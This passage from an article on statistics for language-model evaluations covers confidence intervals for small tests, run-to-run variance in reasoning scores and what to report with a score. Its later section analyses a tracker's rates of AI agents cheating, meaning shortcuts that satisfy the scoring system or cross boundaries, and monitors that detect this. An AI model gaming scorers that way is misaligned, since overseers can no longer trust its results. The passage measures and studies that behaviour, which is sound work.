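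Correcting afterwards is harder when there are very few groups. A common method, the cluster bootstrap, draws whole groups at random from the test with replacement and recalculates the score many times. With ten templates, its 95 percent intervals contained the true score 85 percent of the time. With 40 tasks from a single project they never did, because there was only one group to draw. Qiu instead multiplied the width of the naive interval by the square root of a design effect estimated from other data. The share of intervals containing the true score rose to between 93 and 98 percent for average scores, but only to 76 percent for pass@16 on ten templates.

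### When the usual interval fails on small tests

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many important tests now have only tens or hundreds of questions. In their simulations, nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5 percent of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. The ordinary bootstrap, which resamples single questions, was no better.

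The problem is most obvious near 0 and 100 percent. The table compares the normal interval with three alternatives, for one sample per question.

| Correct answers | Normal | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 30 | 32 to 68 | 33 to 67 | 31 to 69 | 33 to 67 |
| 19 of 20 | 85 to 105 | 76 to 99 | 75 to 99.9 | 76 to 99 |
| 20 of 20 | 100 to 100 | 84 to 100 | 83 to 100 | 84 to 99.9 |

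The normal interval is usable in the first row, even with 30 questions, but it includes impossible values in the second row and has zero width in the third. So the objection matters most for tests that models nearly always pass, including most safety tests. After 100 runs without a failure, the normal interval for the failure rate is 0 to 0, while the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 percent.

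The alternatives take little effort:

- The Wilson interval pulls the score towards 50 percent before adding a margin. With s as the observed share and z = 1.96, it is [ s + z²/2n ± z√( s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n).
- The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact binomial probabilities. It is guaranteed to hold the true value at least 95 percent of the time and is usually wider than necessary.
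- The Bayesian interval starts by treating every accuracy between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After c correct answers out of n, the accuracy follows a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + c and 1 + n − c, and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile.

Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson or Bayesian interval for a single score, and Bayesian methods for anything more complicated. A Bayesian comparison can also give the probability that one model is better than another. Suppose model A gets 18 of 30 questions right and model B gets 15 of a different 30. Despite A's ten-point lead, there is about a 22 percent probability that B is the better model.

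None of the three intervals in the table suits a test with several samples per question, because the answers are then grouped by question. Bowyer and colleagues have a Bayesian method for grouped data that can be used here. It gives each group its own success probability, drawn from a Beta distribution, and estimates that distribution's average and spread together. In their simulations, it was the only method whose intervals contained the true value at the stated rate for every test size. The comparison somewhat favours it, because they generated the data from the method's own assumptions. In further simulations with other distributions of accuracy, the Bayesian intervals were generally at least as reliable as the normal ones.

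This conflicts little with Miller, whose formulas show the sources of noise and how many questions a test needs. Most tests that followed them would be well above the size at which the normal approximation becomes unreliable. A tester who has only 30 questions should plan with those formulas and calculate the interval with one of the alternatives.

### How much reasoning scores vary between runs

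Measured scores vary about as much as the formulas predict. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each on three mathematics tests, changing only the random seed. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs, with the largest variation on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which has 40 problems.

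The upper end of that range is probably the gap between a model's best and worst runs. With 30 independently sampled answers, the standard deviation between runs cannot exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, and it reaches that only if the model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. In a later set of ten runs per model, the researchers found standard deviations of at most 8.9 points on AIME 2024. On MATH500, most were below two points.

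That later set tested whether published improvements hold up. Developers made all the models in the table below by further training the same 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with reinforcement learning. The table gives the average score over ten runs and the standard deviation between single runs.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, the starting point | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
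| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 percent, but the new runs did not reproduce them. Hochlehnert and colleagues found robust gains only for DeepScaleR, and they write that the recent improvements on AIME 2024 lie entirely within the range of the starting model's own runs. That comparison suits a score from a single run but is too strict for an average of ten, which varies only about a third as much. DeepScaleR's lead of 8.3 points on AIME 2024 has a standard error of 2.6, so sampling alone is unlikely to explain it. Open-RS2's lead of 2.6 points is smaller than its standard error of 2.9.

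Single runs would often have ranked the models differently. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, one run each of DeepScaleR and the starting model would put them in the wrong order about 15 percent of the time. For Open-RS2 and the starting model, the figure is nearly 40 percent.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs for tests as small as AIME. Ten runs give a good measurement of the score on those 30 problems but not of mathematical skill in general. For the starting model, the variation between runs implies that w is about 0.07 and v about 0.14. The standard error for general skill is then 8.3 points with one run and 6.9 with ten, and more runs cannot bring it below 6.7. A second set of questions is more informative than more runs. STILL-3's gain shrank from 6.0 points on the 2024 problems to 1.7 on the 2025 ones, while DeepScaleR's stayed at about eight.

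The choice of tasks also limits the precision of larger and newer tests. Li and colleagues tested 18 agents with 20 attempts at each of 507 office tasks, which leaves very little noise from sampling, but the choice of tasks still contributes a standard error of up to 2.1 points to each score. Claude Opus 5 scored 66.5 percent and GPT-5.4 scored 65.4 percent. That difference is too small to show which is better at such work in general, unless a paired, task-by-task analysis is much more precise.

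### How many runs developers and evaluators report

Hochlehnert and colleagues found widely varying settings behind the published AIME 2024 scores of 20 open models. DeepSeek averaged 64 samples per question, while three of the models were scored on one sample and another five on four or five. Temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7, and the maximum length of an answer ranged from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. Two of the models were scored on 64 samples at temperature zero, where samples differ only through hardware and software effects. The researchers also found that changing the temperature alone could move a small model's score by up to 15 points, so these scores are hard to compare even when each is accurate.

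Agent evaluations still often use a single attempt per task, as in the public SWE-bench Verified results that Qiu collected in November 2026. For a system that solves 70 percent of the 500 tasks, the standard error is 2.0 points and the interval is about 66 to 74 percent. Two systems that are a point or two apart could easily rank in the opposite order on another set of similar tasks. But the per-task results are public, so anyone can do the paired comparison.

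### What Gray Swan's cheating rates support

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a test of how often agents cheat. Cheating here means taking a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly, or crossing a boundary on the way. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each variant of a scenario runs five times. The reported rates include:

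| Model | Cheating rate (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

If each scenario had one variant and every run counted equally, each model would have 125 runs and its rate would be a multiple of 0.8 percent. The rates of 4.1 and 62.8 percent are not multiples of 0.8, so either some scenarios have several variants or the average gives some runs more weight.

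The published interval for Claude Opus 5.5, from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, is a better guide to the test's precision. If it is a 95 percent interval, it implies a standard error of about 1.7 points. At a rate of 4.1 percent, about 140 independent runs would give that standard error, so the test is about as precise for this model as 140 independent runs would be, however many runs it actually used.

If we assume 140 runs for every model, we can tell roughly which differences are real. The difference between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is far too large to be due to chance, and Claude Opus 5's rate is about three standard errors above Opus 5.5's. First place is less certain, because rates of 0.8 and 4.1 percent correspond to about one and six cheating runs out of 140. Two models with the same true rate would produce a split at least that uneven about 12 percent of the time.

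Grouping runs by scenario adds to the uncertainty, because five runs of one scenario are much like five samples of one question. If scenarios are weighted equally, a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have a rate of 4 percent. At the other end of the ranking, if Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each tended to cheat in either all runs of a scenario or none, the standard error for each would be about ten points, and their order could easily change with 25 other scenarios. Faisal reports that Gray Swan publishes the data for each model and environment, which would allow a paired comparison within environments.

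The low rates matter most to the argument for such a test. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports the concern that cheating on minor tasks points to worse behaviour when the stakes are higher. If a model cheats in one of 125 runs, the Clopper–Pearson interval for its cheating rate is 0.02 to 4.4 percent, or about 2 to 440 incidents over 10,000 tasks.

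A confidence interval also doesn't account for mistakes in recognising cheating, and more runs would not correct them. The UK AI Security Institute uses an automated monitor to label cheating in its evaluations. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

### What to report with a score

A reader can judge a score, and compare it with another, if the report gives:

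- **Decoding settings:** the exact model version, temperature, truncation rule, maximum answer length, reasoning effort and prompt format.
- **Questions and samples:** the number of questions, the number of independent groups they come from, and the number of samples per question.
- **Estimator:** whether the score is an average, a majority vote, pass@k or pass^k, the value of k, and the formula used to estimate it.
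- **Interval:** the confidence level, the method, and whether the interval covers only the randomness of the answers or the choice of questions as well. For a comparison, the paired difference needs its own interval.
- **Results for each question:** the number of correct samples out of the total, from which others can recalculate everything else.
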